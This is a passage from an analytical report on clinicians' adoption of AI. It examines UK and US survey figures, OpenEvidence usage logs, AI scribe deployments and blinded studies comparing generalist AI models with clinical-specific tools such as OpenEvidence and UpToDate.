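The best trend data outside the US come from general practitioners (GPs), the UK's family doctors. Charlotte Blease of Uppsala University and various co-authors survey about 1,000 of them each winter through Doctors.net.uk, an online network for doctors. Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found that 25% had used generative AI in clinical practice by January 2025, up from 20% in February 2024. A year later the figure was 52%, according to Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*. (They call this a rise of 24 percentage points, but their own figures make it 27.)

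A change in the question may have contributed. In 2026 the researchers asked GPs whether they had "ever purposely used any generative AI tools", and the questionnaire, *Appendix 2. Survey Questions*, lists AI scribes as an example. Their description of the 2025 question doesn't mention scribes. A GP whose only AI tool was the scribe Heidi Health might have answered "no" in 2025 and "yes" in 2026, even if their use of AI hadn't changed.

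The ChatGPT figures limit how large this effect could be, because anyone who had used ChatGPT should have answered "yes" to either wording. ChatGPT users rose from 176 of 1,005 GPs (18%) to 351 of 1,004 (35%). With the older wording, the 2026 total would therefore have been between 35% and 52%, a rise of at least 10 points. The doubling of ChatGPT use is probably the safer measure of growth.

These GPs were volunteers too. While the 2026 survey was open, 9,392 GPs logged in to the site, and about one in nine of them completed the questionnaire in return for a £7.50 shopping voucher. But the researchers recruited in much the same way each year, so the trend across years is more reliable than the figure for any single year.

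The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the GPs' professional body, asked its members a stricter question in July and August 2025. In its *GP Voice Survey* (2025), 28% of 2,108 practising GPs said they were currently using AI tools in their work, which the survey's summary rounds up to "one in three". The RCGP emailed its members, got replies from just under 5% of those it contacted, and weighted the answers from England by age, sex and region.

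*How are GPs using AI?*, an analysis by the Nuffield Trust and the RCGP, also looked at where the tools came from. It found that 13% of GPs used tools from their practice, 11% used tools they had found themselves and 4% used both. So more than half of the users had found at least one tool themselves. Use was higher in England (31%) than in Scotland (20%) or Northern Ireland (9%), and higher among GPs in affluent areas (35%) than in deprived ones (27%). The gap between affluent and deprived areas was mainly in tools that practices supply, which suggests that money or management matters as well as the GP's own interest.

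The two GP surveys from 2025 found 25% and 28%, both within the margin of error of Elsevier's 34% for the UK that spring. These lower results are consistent with the suspicion that Elsevier's recruitment may make its figures somewhat too high, but they don't suggest that the figures are far too high.

### Other doctors and nurses

The American Academy of Family Physicians and Rock Health, which invests in digital health companies, surveyed 1,267 primary care physicians and other clinicians in the autumn of 2024. Half had used AI for at least one task at work (Waldren, 2025, *Survey*). That is close to the 48% of all US doctors in the AMA's 2024 survey, although the AMA counted current use rather than any past use.

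Surveys of specialist groups can find much higher AI use. *Artificial intelligence in rheumatology and paediatric rheumatology* covers an international survey by EMEUNET, a European network for young rheumatologists. Nearly 87% of respondents had used AI in clinical practice or research. The most common use of language models was correcting text and grammar (65%), and only about 6% had used AI for decision support. More than a third had paid for a subscription. These results reflect a sample of young doctors who write papers, and Elsevier also takes some of its respondents from a database of published authors.

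Most of the figures for nurses come from companies that sell products to hospitals or clinicians. One of these, Wolters Kluwer, found that the share of US nurses who had never used AI at work fell from 34% in 2025 to 18% in 2026. Among doctors, it fell from 43% to 9%. The 2026 sample was also small, so these percentages deserve less weight than those from the AMA or the GP surveys.

### How the questions differ

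| Survey | Who answered | When | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waldren | 1,267 US primary care clinicians | September to November 2024 | Whether they had used AI for at least one task at work | 50% |
| Blease and colleagues, 2025 | 1,005 UK GPs | January 2025 | Whether they had ever purposely used generative AI in clinical practice | 25% |
| RCGP | 2,108 UK GPs | July to August 2025 | "Are you currently using any AI tools in your work as a GP?" | 28% |
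| Blease and colleagues, 2026 | 1,004 UK GPs | January 2026 | "Have you ever purposely used any generative AI tools", including scribes, in "any aspect of clinical practice?" | 52% |
| AMA | 1,342 US doctors | January to February 2026 | Which of 17 "AI use cases do you currently incorporate into your practice?" | 72% |
| Wolters Kluwer | 355 US doctors and nurses | 2026 | Whether they had ever used AI at work | Doctors 91%, nurses 82% |

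(Words in quotation marks are the survey's own. The other questions are paraphrases.)

The AMA's list probably identifies AI users whom a single question would miss. A hospital doctor whose record system suggests billing codes and translates leaflets may think of ChatGPT when asked "Do you use AI for work?" and answer "no". That doctor would tick two boxes on a list that includes billing codes and translation. The list also gives people 17 chances to say "yes", and one tick is enough to count as a user.

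The 52% of GPs includes anyone who has ever used AI, even someone who tried ChatGPT for a referral letter in 2024 and gave up, whereas the RCGP's 28% includes only current users. The surveys were also five months apart, and use among GPs was climbing quickly, so the difference in wording can't explain the whole 24-point gap.

A smaller comparison has the same problem. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of 1,003 GPs on Doctors.net.uk in August 2025, 14% currently used AI scribes and another 39% planned to adopt them soon. By January, 21% of GPs on the same network had used AI to write notes during a consultation. The January figure may be higher because some GPs carried out their plans, or because it includes some who tried a scribe once and dropped it.

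Survey results depend most on whether they count any use of AI or only frequent use. *Digital health applications, telemedicine and large language models in dermatology* found that 45% of German dermatologists used language models professionally, but only 14% did so weekly and 6% daily. Of the rheumatologists, 87% had used AI and about 25% used it daily or almost daily. The GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine* describes an older survey of nearly 1,000 UK doctors, in which 29% had used AI in the previous year. The magazine Pulse reported that 56% of those users, or about 16% of all the doctors, used it at least weekly.

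Wolters Kluwer found that 74% of doctors use AI weekly, more than three times the German figure. Some of the gap must be real, since American doctors seem to have taken up AI quickly and the Wolters Kluwer survey asked about more than language models. But both surveys relied on volunteers, and such a wide gap is a reason not to treat either sample as typical.

### From the AMA's 72% to Elsevier's 57%

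The AMA and Elsevier figures both cover doctors in the same winter, so the 15-point gap between them is a good test of how far the effects of different survey methods can be measured.

| Difference | Effect of moving from the AMA's method to Elsevier's | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Up or down | About 3 points |
| Date: Elsevier started in December | Down | 1 or 2 points |
| Country: the world instead of the US | Up | About 12 points, on 2025 figures |
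| Wording: any work, and perhaps any past use | Up | Unknown |
| One question instead of a list | Down | Unknown |
| Recruitment | Unknown | Unknown |

Reported use rose 24 points between the AMA's last two surveys, which were one to two years apart, or 1 to 2 points a month. The two sets of answers being compared here were collected about a month apart, so the difference in dates would account for about 1 to 2 points.

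Country works against the obvious explanation. It is tempting to assume that Elsevier's figure is lower because it includes countries where doctors have less access to AI. But in Elsevier's 2025 survey, 36% of US clinicians had used AI for work, compared with 48% worldwide. If American doctors still trailed by 12 points in 2026, moving from the US to the world should raise the AMA's figure, not lower it:

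72% − 2 (date) + 12 (country) = 82%

That leaves 25 points to explain instead of 15. The 12-point figure is uncertain because it is based on 247 American doctors and nurses in spring 2025, and American doctors may have caught up since. If they have caught up completely, 13 points remain to explain.

Elsevier's broader wording should also raise its figure, because its 2025 question counted any past use for any kind of work, while the AMA asked what doctors currently use in their practice. So the AMA's list and the differences in recruitment must together account for a difference of at least 13 points, allowing for chance variation, and perhaps 25 or more.

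An earlier pair of surveys shows a similar gap. The AMA found 48% of US doctors using AI in 2024. Some months later, when use should have been higher, Elsevier found 36% of US clinicians using it, 12 points lower. Elsevier's figure includes nurses, but nurses worldwide used AI about as much as doctors that year.

Nobody can yet tell how much of this remainder comes from the list and how much from the recruitment. The AMA could measure the list's effect by giving a random half of its next sample a single yes-or-no question and the other half the list. It could also publish how many of the 72% ticked only one box, since those doctors are the most likely to have answered "no" to a single question. The effect of recruitment is harder to measure, and the AMA would first have to disclose how it found its respondents.

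### Where the surveys agree and clash

The other surveys differ most sharply from Elsevier's on growth. Between 2025 and 2026, Elsevier's total rose by one percentage point. The share of UK GPs who had used generative AI rose by 27 points over the same period, or at least 10 after allowing for the new wording. The AMA's figure rose by 24 points from 2024, and the share of doctors in Wolters Kluwer's surveys who had ever used AI at work rose by 34 points in a year. Each of these comparisons has flaws, but the flaws are unlikely to bias them all in the same direction. Together they support the view that Elsevier's total stayed flat because of a change in who answered. They cover mainly the US and Europe, so they can't show what happened in China, where Elsevier's figures fell most.

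Elsevier and Wolters Kluwer both found that doctors moved ahead of nurses in AI use between 2025 and 2026, but they disagree on whether nurses' use rose or fell. In Wolters Kluwer's surveys, nurses led doctors by 66% to 57% in 2025 but trailed them a year later, even though nurses' use rose by 16 points to 82%. In Elsevier's, the two professions were level in 2025, and doctors were 16 points ahead in 2026, when nurses' use had fallen by about 7 points to 41%. A real fall seems unlikely, because nurses, at least in the US, had more AI tools around them in 2026 than the year before. Elsevier's figure may still be closer to the true figure for nurses worldwide than Wolters Kluwer's, which covers only US nurses and counts anyone who has tried AI once.

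The surveys' results are much closer for particular tasks than for overall AI use, which ranges from 48% to 72%. In the AMA's survey, 17% of doctors use AI to help with diagnosis. Among UK GPs, 14% (145 of 1,004) had used it to suggest possible diagnoses. Elsevier's 2025 figure for making clinical decisions was 16% of clinicians. These figures are similar even though the samples and question wording differ. People may find it easier to remember whether they have asked AI for a diagnosis than to decide whether they "use AI". Some of the agreement could be luck, since the Elsevier figure is older and includes nurses.

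In almost every survey, clinicians use AI more for writing and reading than for diagnosis. About half of the UK GPs who use generative AI had written letters with it, and 41% had used a tool that takes notes during the consultation. Among these users, 47% of locums, who fill in at different practices, used AI for possible diagnoses, compared with 21% of GP partners. Locums were only about half as likely as partners to use it for notes during a consultation. They can open ChatGPT anywhere, but the practice usually has to set up a note-taking tool.

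Younger doctors use AI more, at least in Europe. Among UK GPs, 67% of those aged 35 or under use it, compared with 36% of those aged 56 or over, and the German dermatologists show the same pattern. Elsevier doesn't weight its answers by age, so if its survey reached more older doctors than the year before, it would understate the growth in use.

Most users say AI helps them. Among UK GPs who use it, 71% in 2025 and 70% in 2026 said it had reduced their work burden. The group of users doubled in that time, so newer users seem about as satisfied as earlier ones. The General Medical Council's *AI and smarter systems help doctors reclaim time for patients* (2026) reports similar results from a survey of more than 4,600 doctors. More than a quarter described improvements that had helped them give good care, and AI and better patient information systems were among the most cited. However, many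 of those doctors were referring to a new electronic record system in Northern Ireland, and none of these surveys timed anyone's work.

The AMA's results show more positive attitudes toward AI than Elsevier's. The share of US doctors who think AI gives them at least some advantage in caring for patients rose from 65% in 2023 to 76% in 2026, while only about a third of doctors in Elsevier's survey call today's tools trustworthy. But only 37% of the AMA's doctors are more excited than concerned about AI, and 71% worry about patients' privacy when they use tools their institution didn't provide, compared with 42% for tools it did.

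How much doctors worry about AI eroding skills depends on whose skills they are asked about. In the AMA's survey, 70% were seriously concerned about the skills of medical students and trainees, but only 28% feared for their own. A question about "clinicians' skills" in general could produce almost any figure between the two.

All the surveys that asked about training found too little of it. In the US, 27% of doctors had received no AI training from any source, and just 11% of those with some training (8% of all doctors) had received "a lot". In the UK, 95% of GPs had received no AI training from their employer by January 2025. Most GPs (85%) said their employer had not encouraged them to use generative AI, but only 3% said their employer had forbidden it.

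## Records of what clinicians ask AI

Clinicians answering a survey may misremember how often they use AI or disagree about what counts as AI. Software logs can avoid both problems by recording each use as it happens. If a doctor who answers "frequently" asked only three questions last month, the log will show three. But a log covers only the users of one product, so it can't show how many other clinicians use a rival product or no AI at all.

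### What clinicians asked OpenEvidence

The largest study of such a log appeared in *JAMA* on 15 October 2026. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues analysed the questions that US clinicians typed into OpenEvidence, a free AI tool made for clinical use, between January 2024 and June 2026. In that time 952,008 verified clinicians, including 556,200 doctors, asked about 271 million questions, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). The number of clinicians using the tool each month rose from 355 to 703,265.

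Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes these users as doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put employment in 2024 at about 840,000 doctors, 320,000 nurse practitioners and 160,000 physician assistants, or 1.32 million people. The share using OpenEvidence in June 2026 was therefore:

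703,265 ÷ 1,320,000 ≈ 53%

The true share is probably a little lower, because Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026) lists pharmacists and other health workers among the users. If these other workers made up a tenth of June's users, the share would be 48%. Either way, about half of the Americans in these three professions used one AI product in June.

OpenEvidence has claimed higher use. Its representatives said in an NBC News report, reposted as beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*, that roughly 650,000 US doctors, almost two-thirds of the total, actively use it. The study found that only 556,200 doctors had used it at all by the end of June. If doctors made up 58% of June's users, as they did of all users, about 410,000 were active that month. That is 49% of employed doctors, or 41% of the roughly one million doctors implied by the company's percentage.

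Gesund.at reports that the average number of questions per active user rose from 18 a month to almost 40. Dividing all 271 million questions by 703,265 users and 30 months gives only 13 a month, because most users joined partway through. In June 2026, clinicians asked up to 28 million questions, about a tenth of the 30-month total.

Across the whole period, doctors asked an average of 37.1 questions in each month they used the tool, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants asked 44.5. Doctors asked 172.1 million questions in total, which works out to about eight months of use per doctor. Their monthly average is a little under two questions per working day, or one for every 13 or 14 patients if a doctor sees 24 a day, the average in Elsevier's 2025 report.

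*OpenEvidence* (2026), a summary of the study for Swiss doctors, calls the platform a daily work tool and reports that 90% of users return from one month to the next. This high rate still allows for a lot of turnover. If one user in ten left each month and none came back, 28% of the original group would remain after a year.

Doctors who had graduated within the past ten years used OpenEvidence about two and a half times as much as expected from their share of the workforce, and doctors still in specialist training used it 1.84 times as much as expected. Use was also above average in cancer care, internal medicine and family medicine, and low in eye surgery, orthopaedics and radiology.

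### Treatment, diagnosis and unfamiliar fields

Jena's team used a large language model to sort 38.8 million questions, about one in seven, by purpose and medical topic. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of questions. Doctors asked most often about treatment and management (33.1%), followed by drug information (14.1%) and diagnosis (13.9%).

Those three subjects add up to 61.1%, so the researchers must have counted at least one of them, presumably drug information, separately from clinical decisions. But the answer to a question about a drug's side effects can easily change a prescription. With drug information included, as many as two-thirds of the questions may have directly concerned a patient's care. The rest could include reading up on research or studying for exams, for which OpenEvidence also offers tools.

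With 38.8 million questions, chance hardly affects these percentages, but a consistent mistake by the language model would distort them however many questions it classified. For example, the model might label a question as "treatment" whenever a doctor describes symptoms and asks what to do next. If a tenth of the questions labelled "treatment" were really about diagnosis, the correct share for diagnosis would be 17.2% rather than 13.9%.

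The split between treatment and diagnosis questions also varies by product. KevinMD's *Doctors using AI are not being replaced by it* (2026), a commentary by the physician executive Neha Pathak, describes an analysis of millions of AI sessions on another medical reference tool, open to more than 13 million clinicians worldwide. Roughly 40% of searches there were for information about diagnoses, almost three times the share on OpenEvidence. Some of that gap may come from how searches were labeled, since "information about diagnoses" could include reading about a disease the doctor has already identified. Clinicians mostly ask OpenEvidence about treatment, but that finding can't yet be extended to AI tools in general.

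Many of the questions clinicians asked OpenEvidence were outside their own specialty. The share of such questions ranged from 35% to 88% across specialties and was highest in emergency medicine. Jena considers this one of the study's two main findings and told Harvard Medical School that doctors often use AI "in areas where they don't have specific expertise".

The 88% probably overstates the problem, because emergency doctors treat heart attacks, broken wrists and overdoses in the same shift, and a classification by medical topic will assign most of that ordinary work to other specialties. The 35% is more informative, because even in the specialty with the lowest share, more than a third of questions were about another field. A kidney specialist who asks about a skin rash has more to gain from a good answer than a dermatologist would, but is less likely to notice if the answer is wrong.

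An editorial published with the study warned that a citation doesn't show that the tool interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient. It also questioned whether ready-made summaries help young doctors learn or spare them the effort that builds clinical reasoning. Nonalgorithmic proposes testing trainees on the same problems without the tool at the start and end of their training, and measuring how often clinicians check an answer. OpenEvidence could measure part of this checking itself by counting how often users open a cited source. The result would be a useful comparison with the share of US doctors and nurses, 77%, who told Wolters Kluwer that they verify AI output.

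Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the study, which had federal funding. But three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the publisher of *JAMA* licenses content to the platform. OpenEvidence also holds the log, so outside researchers would need its cooperation to repeat the analysis. These ties matter less for a count of questions than they would for a test of accuracy, and the study's count of doctors was lower than the company's own.

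### How many visits an AI scribe covers

Hospitals can measure the use of AI scribes more completely, because they know which clinicians have access and how many patients those clinicians see. They can calculate both the share of clinicians who have ever used the scribe and the share of visits or notes for which clinicians use it. The second figure is usually much lower.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville gave more than 2,400 clinicians access to an ambient scribe on 15 January 2025. Wright, Nall and colleagues (2025) found in *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* that 1,223 of the clinicians had used it by the end of March. The Cleveland Clinic began a larger rollout that month. Merlino, Blue and colleagues (2026) report on its first year in *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*. Several of them work for Ambience Healthcare,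 which sells the scribe.

One more study covers a network of emergency departments (*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*), and another covers outpatient clinics in Spain (*Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care*).

| Where | Period | Used the scribe at least once | How much it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | January to March 2025 | About half of those with access | 20% of visit notes in the last week |
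| Cleveland Clinic | March 2025 to 2026 | 79% of 6,130 eligible clinicians | 70% of visits, among established users only |
| Emergency departments | May 2024 to June 2025 | 50% of 329 clinicians | 8.6% of notes |
| Spanish outpatient clinics | September 2024 to December 2025 | – | 31% of consultations by the end |

At Vanderbilt, 1,032 clinicians used the scribe in the last 30 days of the study, about 43% of those with access. If they wrote as many notes as their colleagues, they used it for a little under half of their notes. Some clinicians never tried it because it didn't work on Android phones or because they hadn't heard of it. Others stopped because editing a draft took longer than writing the note, or because the software worked poorly for patients with several problems at once.

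The Cleveland Clinic's 70% covers only clinicians who had used the scribe at least 50 times, which excludes anyone who gave up early. If all 4,826 clinicians who ever tried the scribe had used it that consistently, and had seen as many patients as their colleagues, it would have covered about 55% of eligible visits. The real figure must be lower, but is probably still well above Vanderbilt's. Cleveland had a full year rather than eleven weeks, required training before giving access, and let department heads follow their staff's progress on a dashboard.

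In the emergency departments, clinicians made 17,780 recordings but signed notes from only 13,400 of them, so counting recordings would overstate use by about a third. The paper also gives the scribe's share of encounters as 16.4%, but that figure is doubtful because it relies on 42,610 encounters having at least one AI note each, and the paper reports only 26,583 AI notes in total.

A small number of users can account for most of the activity. Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *AI assisted notetaking gains steady support from Kaiser Permanente physicians* reports that 7,260 doctors in its Californian medical group used a scribe in 2,576,627 patient encounters between October 2023 and December 2024. Of these doctors, 3,447 used it at least 100 times. The other 3,813 used it 99 times at most, so together they can't have accounted for more than:

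3,813 × 99 ÷ 2,576,627 ≈ 15%

The more frequent users, just under half of the group, therefore accounted for at least 85% of the encounters. *Ambient AI Scribes*, a blog post by the scribe software vendor Mobius MD, puts the top third's share at nearly 90%. By that figure, doctors in the top third used the scribe about 960 times each on average and the rest about 50 times, so few doctors' use was close to the group average of 355.

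### Where logs support or correct the surveys

Everyone in the OpenEvidence log has used at least one AI tool, so the log sets a minimum for AI use in the US. By June 2026, it included 56% to 66% of all US doctors, depending on how one counts them. The AMA survey's finding that 72% of US doctors use AI for at least one task is therefore plausible. The AMA's headline figure of 81% adds the 9% who were unsure what their practice offers. Elsevier's figure of 36% for US clinicians, from spring 2025, now looks badly out of date.

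The log also helps to interpret the 15-point gap between the AMA survey's 72% and Elsevier's worldwide 57% for doctors. About 2 points of that gap can be attributed to the AMA survey's slightly later date. If American doctors had caught up with the world by early 2026, question wording and recruitment would account for the other 13 points. If they still trailed by 12 points, only 45% of them would have used AI, and wording and recruitment would have to account for about 25 points. The log makes a figure as low as 45% unlikely, although some of its users joined after Elsevier's survey closed.

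The AMA found in early 2026 that 39% of doctors used AI to summarise research and standards of care. This is consistent with the 41% to 49% who were active on OpenEvidence a few months later. In the OpenEvidence log, younger US doctors also use AI more than older ones, as in the European surveys.

Surveys may underestimate how many doctors use AI for diagnosis. Only 17% of doctors told the AMA that they used AI to help with it. But at the average rates in the log, an active doctor asked roughly five diagnostic questions a month. If half of June's active doctors asked at least one, then at least 20% of the profession would have used this one product for diagnosis. Doctors may not think of looking up the causes of a symptom as "help with diagnosis".

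A yes-or-no survey would count a Kaiser doctor who tried the scribe twice the same as one who used it for a thousand visits. Surveys of users can also mislead. At Vanderbilt, 91% of respondents (about 190 of 209) said they would be disappointed to lose the scribe. Those 190 were 8% of the clinicians who had access. Many of those who didn't reply may have felt the same, but the hospital sent the survey only to people who had used the scribe.

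### Nurses, other countries and private accounts

None of these logs shows whether nurses' use of AI is rising or falling. The OpenEvidence study includes nurse practitioners, but they diagnose and prescribe, so their questions are more like a doctor's than a ward nurse's. Hospitals have introduced AI scribes mainly for doctors and others who write visit notes. The Cleveland Clinic and its supplier are still developing tools for nurses.

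There are few records from outside the US. OpenEvidence says it has another 1.2 million users abroad, but the *JAMA* study excludes them, and the company withdrew from the European Union in spring 2026. The Spanish figures show that scribes can spread quickly in Europe too, but not what Spanish doctors ask chatbots. No comparable data cover China, where Elsevier's figures are hardest to interpret.

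The largest gap in these records is probably the use of generalist tools. Clinicians in Elsevier's survey use generalist tools more often than clinical-specific ones, and a question typed into ChatGPT on a doctor's own phone appears in neither OpenEvidence's log nor the hospital's. Hospitals can also be unaware that their doctors use a specialist tool. The Miami Herald reported that a third of the 9,000 doctors at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, regularly used OpenEvidence before the health system's executives found out in a meeting with OpenEvidence's leaders. The logs therefore understate how much clinicians use AI overall, by an amount nobody has measured.

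A log of questions also doesn't record what happens after the AI replies. If a doctor asks which antibiotic suits a patient with failing kidneys, OpenEvidence has a record of the question and its reply, but not of whether the doctor followed the advice or the patient recovered. Researchers could check the replies for accuracy, but according to *OpenEvidence*, the Swiss summary, most published tests of these tools have used diagnostic cases and exam questions. Doctors on the platform ask about treatment more than twice as often as about diagnosis.

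## Blinded comparisons of generalist and clinical-specific tools

When Elsevier says that clinicians rely too much on generalist AI tools, it assumes that clinical-specific ones would serve them better. The survey supports this only with clinicians' opinions, which rate clinical-specific tools higher for reliability, authority and safety. But clinicians know which tool they are rating, and may trust an answer more under a medical publisher's name than under ChatGPT's. A fair test has to judge the answers themselves, preferably with the tools' names hidden. Three research teams published large comparisons of this kind in the summer of 2026, and their results conflict.

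### Elsevier's argument

In Elsevier's white paper, Goyal makes the fullest case for clinical-specific tools. He argues that ClinicalKey AI's curated library, with daily updates across more than 1,000 journals, reduces the work clinicians do to trace and check sources. He also wants a known organisation to be responsible for the content, so that clinicians are not the last safeguard against an unvetted tool.

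The argument that clinical tools' answers are easier to check is the strongest, because it holds even if both kinds of tool make the same number of mistakes. Suppose each gets 5 answers in 100 wrong, and doctors catch four of the five when the source is one click away but only two when it isn't. They would miss one wrong answer with the clinical tool and three with the generalist one.

At least one clinical-specific tool cites real sources. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts, and confirmed none as invented. They did not test whether the references support the answers. The answers averaged 33 references each, more than a busy doctor is likely to open.

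Neither kind of tool has a clear advantage in accountability. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, gives its clinicians a version of GPT that complies with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A hospital can therefore supervise the use of a generalist model too.

### Generalist models lead in the NYU study

On 12 June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study by Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone that contradicts Elsevier's assumption. They compared three generalist models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) with two clinical-specific tools (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI). The generalist models scored higher on all three question sets.

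One set had 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Software compared each system's answer with the official key.

Another 500 came from HealthBench, which OpenAI built from 5,000 realistic conversations about health. Its rubrics list points that physicians think a good or bad answer would contain. GPT-5.2, Gemini and Claude applied the rubrics and settled disagreements by majority vote, so three of the five tools being compared also graded the answers.

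The last 100 were questions that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's version of GPT during their normal work. For these the researchers added a sixth system, Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results. Twelve US physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three of the twelve, chosen at random, rated each answer:

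100 questions × 6 systems × 3 raters = 1,800 ratings

Each physician therefore rated about 150 answers. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, an article for the German technology site Heise, reports the scores:

| System | Exam questions correct | HealthBench, out of 100 | Real questions, 1 to 4 | Real questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
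| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 | 19% |

On the exam, Claude answered 451 questions correctly and OpenEvidence answered 448, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gaps on HealthBench are much larger. On the real questions, the physicians rated Claude an average of 0.28 points higher than OpenEvidence, equivalent to marking OpenEvidence one step lower in 28 of every 100 ratings.

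All twelve physicians ranked the generalist models above the two clinical tools, according to Vishwanath and colleagues' *Peer Review File* (2026). The physicians agreed less about individual answers. Their scores seldom differed by more than one step, but that is easy to achieve when most answers score 3 or 4 on a four-step scale.

The researchers concluded that OpenEvidence's weakness was communication rather than knowledge, because its lowest score was 2.84 for clarity. That explains only part of the gap. If the overall score is a simple average of the four ratings, OpenEvidence's average on the other three was:

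(4 × 3.24 − 2.84) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.37

This is still below the overall score of every generalist model.

UpToDate's low score may reflect its refusals more than its answers. The researchers left refusals out when they sorted the physicians' comments on low-scoring answers, which suggests that a refusal usually got a low score. If each of the 19 refusals scored 1, the other 81 answers averaged:

(3.17 − 0.19) ÷ 0.81 ≈ 3.68

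That would put UpToDate's answers level with Gemini's. A doctor who gets no answer has to look elsewhere, but that is less dangerous than getting a wrong one. If the researchers instead left refusals out of the average, UpToDate's answers were the weakest.

The physicians flagged answers as harmful or invented at rates that did not differ significantly between systems. But in their written comments, they mentioned missing safety-critical information 12 times for OpenEvidence, compared with two to four times for each generalist model. These counts are weak evidence because comments were optional and the researchers devised the categories afterwards.

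### Objections to the NYU study

OpenEvidence's main complaint is that the generalist models may have learned the answers to MedQA and HealthBench, since both tests are public and the models are trained on large parts of the internet. Daniel Nadler, who heads OpenEvidence, said the company had chosen not to train on them (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*). The NYU researchers accepted that they couldn't rule out that the generalist models had seen these questions. But the generalist models also led on the hospital's questions, which had never been public.

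The generalist models also had the advantage of being tested later on MedQA and HealthBench. The clinical tools answered those questions between September and November 2025, and the generalist models answered them in February 2026. Every system answered the hospital's questions in February, so the timing doesn't affect that comparison.

The exam questions now show little difference between top models. TechTarget reports that a newer OpenEvidence model answered all 660 questions in one MedQA test correctly, while Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, or about two questions fewer. OpenEvidence published that result itself, despite criticizing the NYU team for using MedQA.

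The *Nature Medicine* reviewers were more concerned about the graders. In the first version of the study, an OpenAI model alone graded the answers to OpenAI's own benchmark, and no physician had rated any answers. In response, the researchers added the panel of three models and the test with twelve physicians. They now describe the physicians' ratings as their primary evidence and HealthBench as supplementary. Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer's health business, told Palmer that AI graders "tend to reward family resemblance".

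The objections to the 100 hospital questions are different. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the researchers published sample questions and their scoring guide but not the full set. Nobody outside the team can therefore check whether the 100 are typical or repeat the test on them. OpenEvidence also complained that the researchers had not explained how they chose the questions.

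Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who had no part in the study, told Spichak that this kind of rating favours generalist models because they are more fluent and conversational. A reviewer had suggested matching the length or format of the answers, but the researchers refused because they considered a clear layout part of what makes an answer useful to a clinician. Their decision is reasonable if the aim is to choose a product, but it makes the study less useful for judging which system gives more accurate medical information, since a well-written answer may also seem more correct.

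OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its software to power a competing product and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company declined. It called on the journal to retract the study and apologise publicly. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the journal and the institution require. The team submitted the paper on 1 December 2025, six months before it appeared. A competing product could give researchers a motive to pick questions that suit GPT, which is another reason to publish all the questions, but it could hardly have influenced how twelve physicians rated answers whose source they didn't know.

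### OpenEvidence leads on its own users' questions

Three days after the NYU study appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison, according to Palmer. The group published it as a preprint less than two weeks later. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that physicians preferred OpenEvidence to three generalist models on all five measures.

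The researchers used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June 2026. An AI model slightly reworded each question to remove identifying details. The 149 US physicians who graded the answers received questions from their own specialty. They saw two answers side by side, with the systems' names hidden, and chose the better one or called them equal. The other systems were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search switched on.

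The main result is a "win difference", the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence won 45.0% of its comparisons with GPT-5.5 and lost 14.7%, a win difference of 30.3 points. The physicians called the other 40% equal. The table gives each system's average against the other three, among physicians who saw the answers without citations:

| Measure | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
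|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Ease of verification | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

OpenEvidence had its largest lead on source quality, even though these physicians couldn't see the citations. They could judge the sources only where the text named a guideline or a trial. Some may have picked the answer they liked better and favoured it on every measure.

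GPT-5.5's poor results have a lot to do with the length of its answers. Its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and when its answer was longer, it won on accuracy about as often as it lost. OpenEvidence stayed ahead on accuracy by 17 points even when its answer was shorter.

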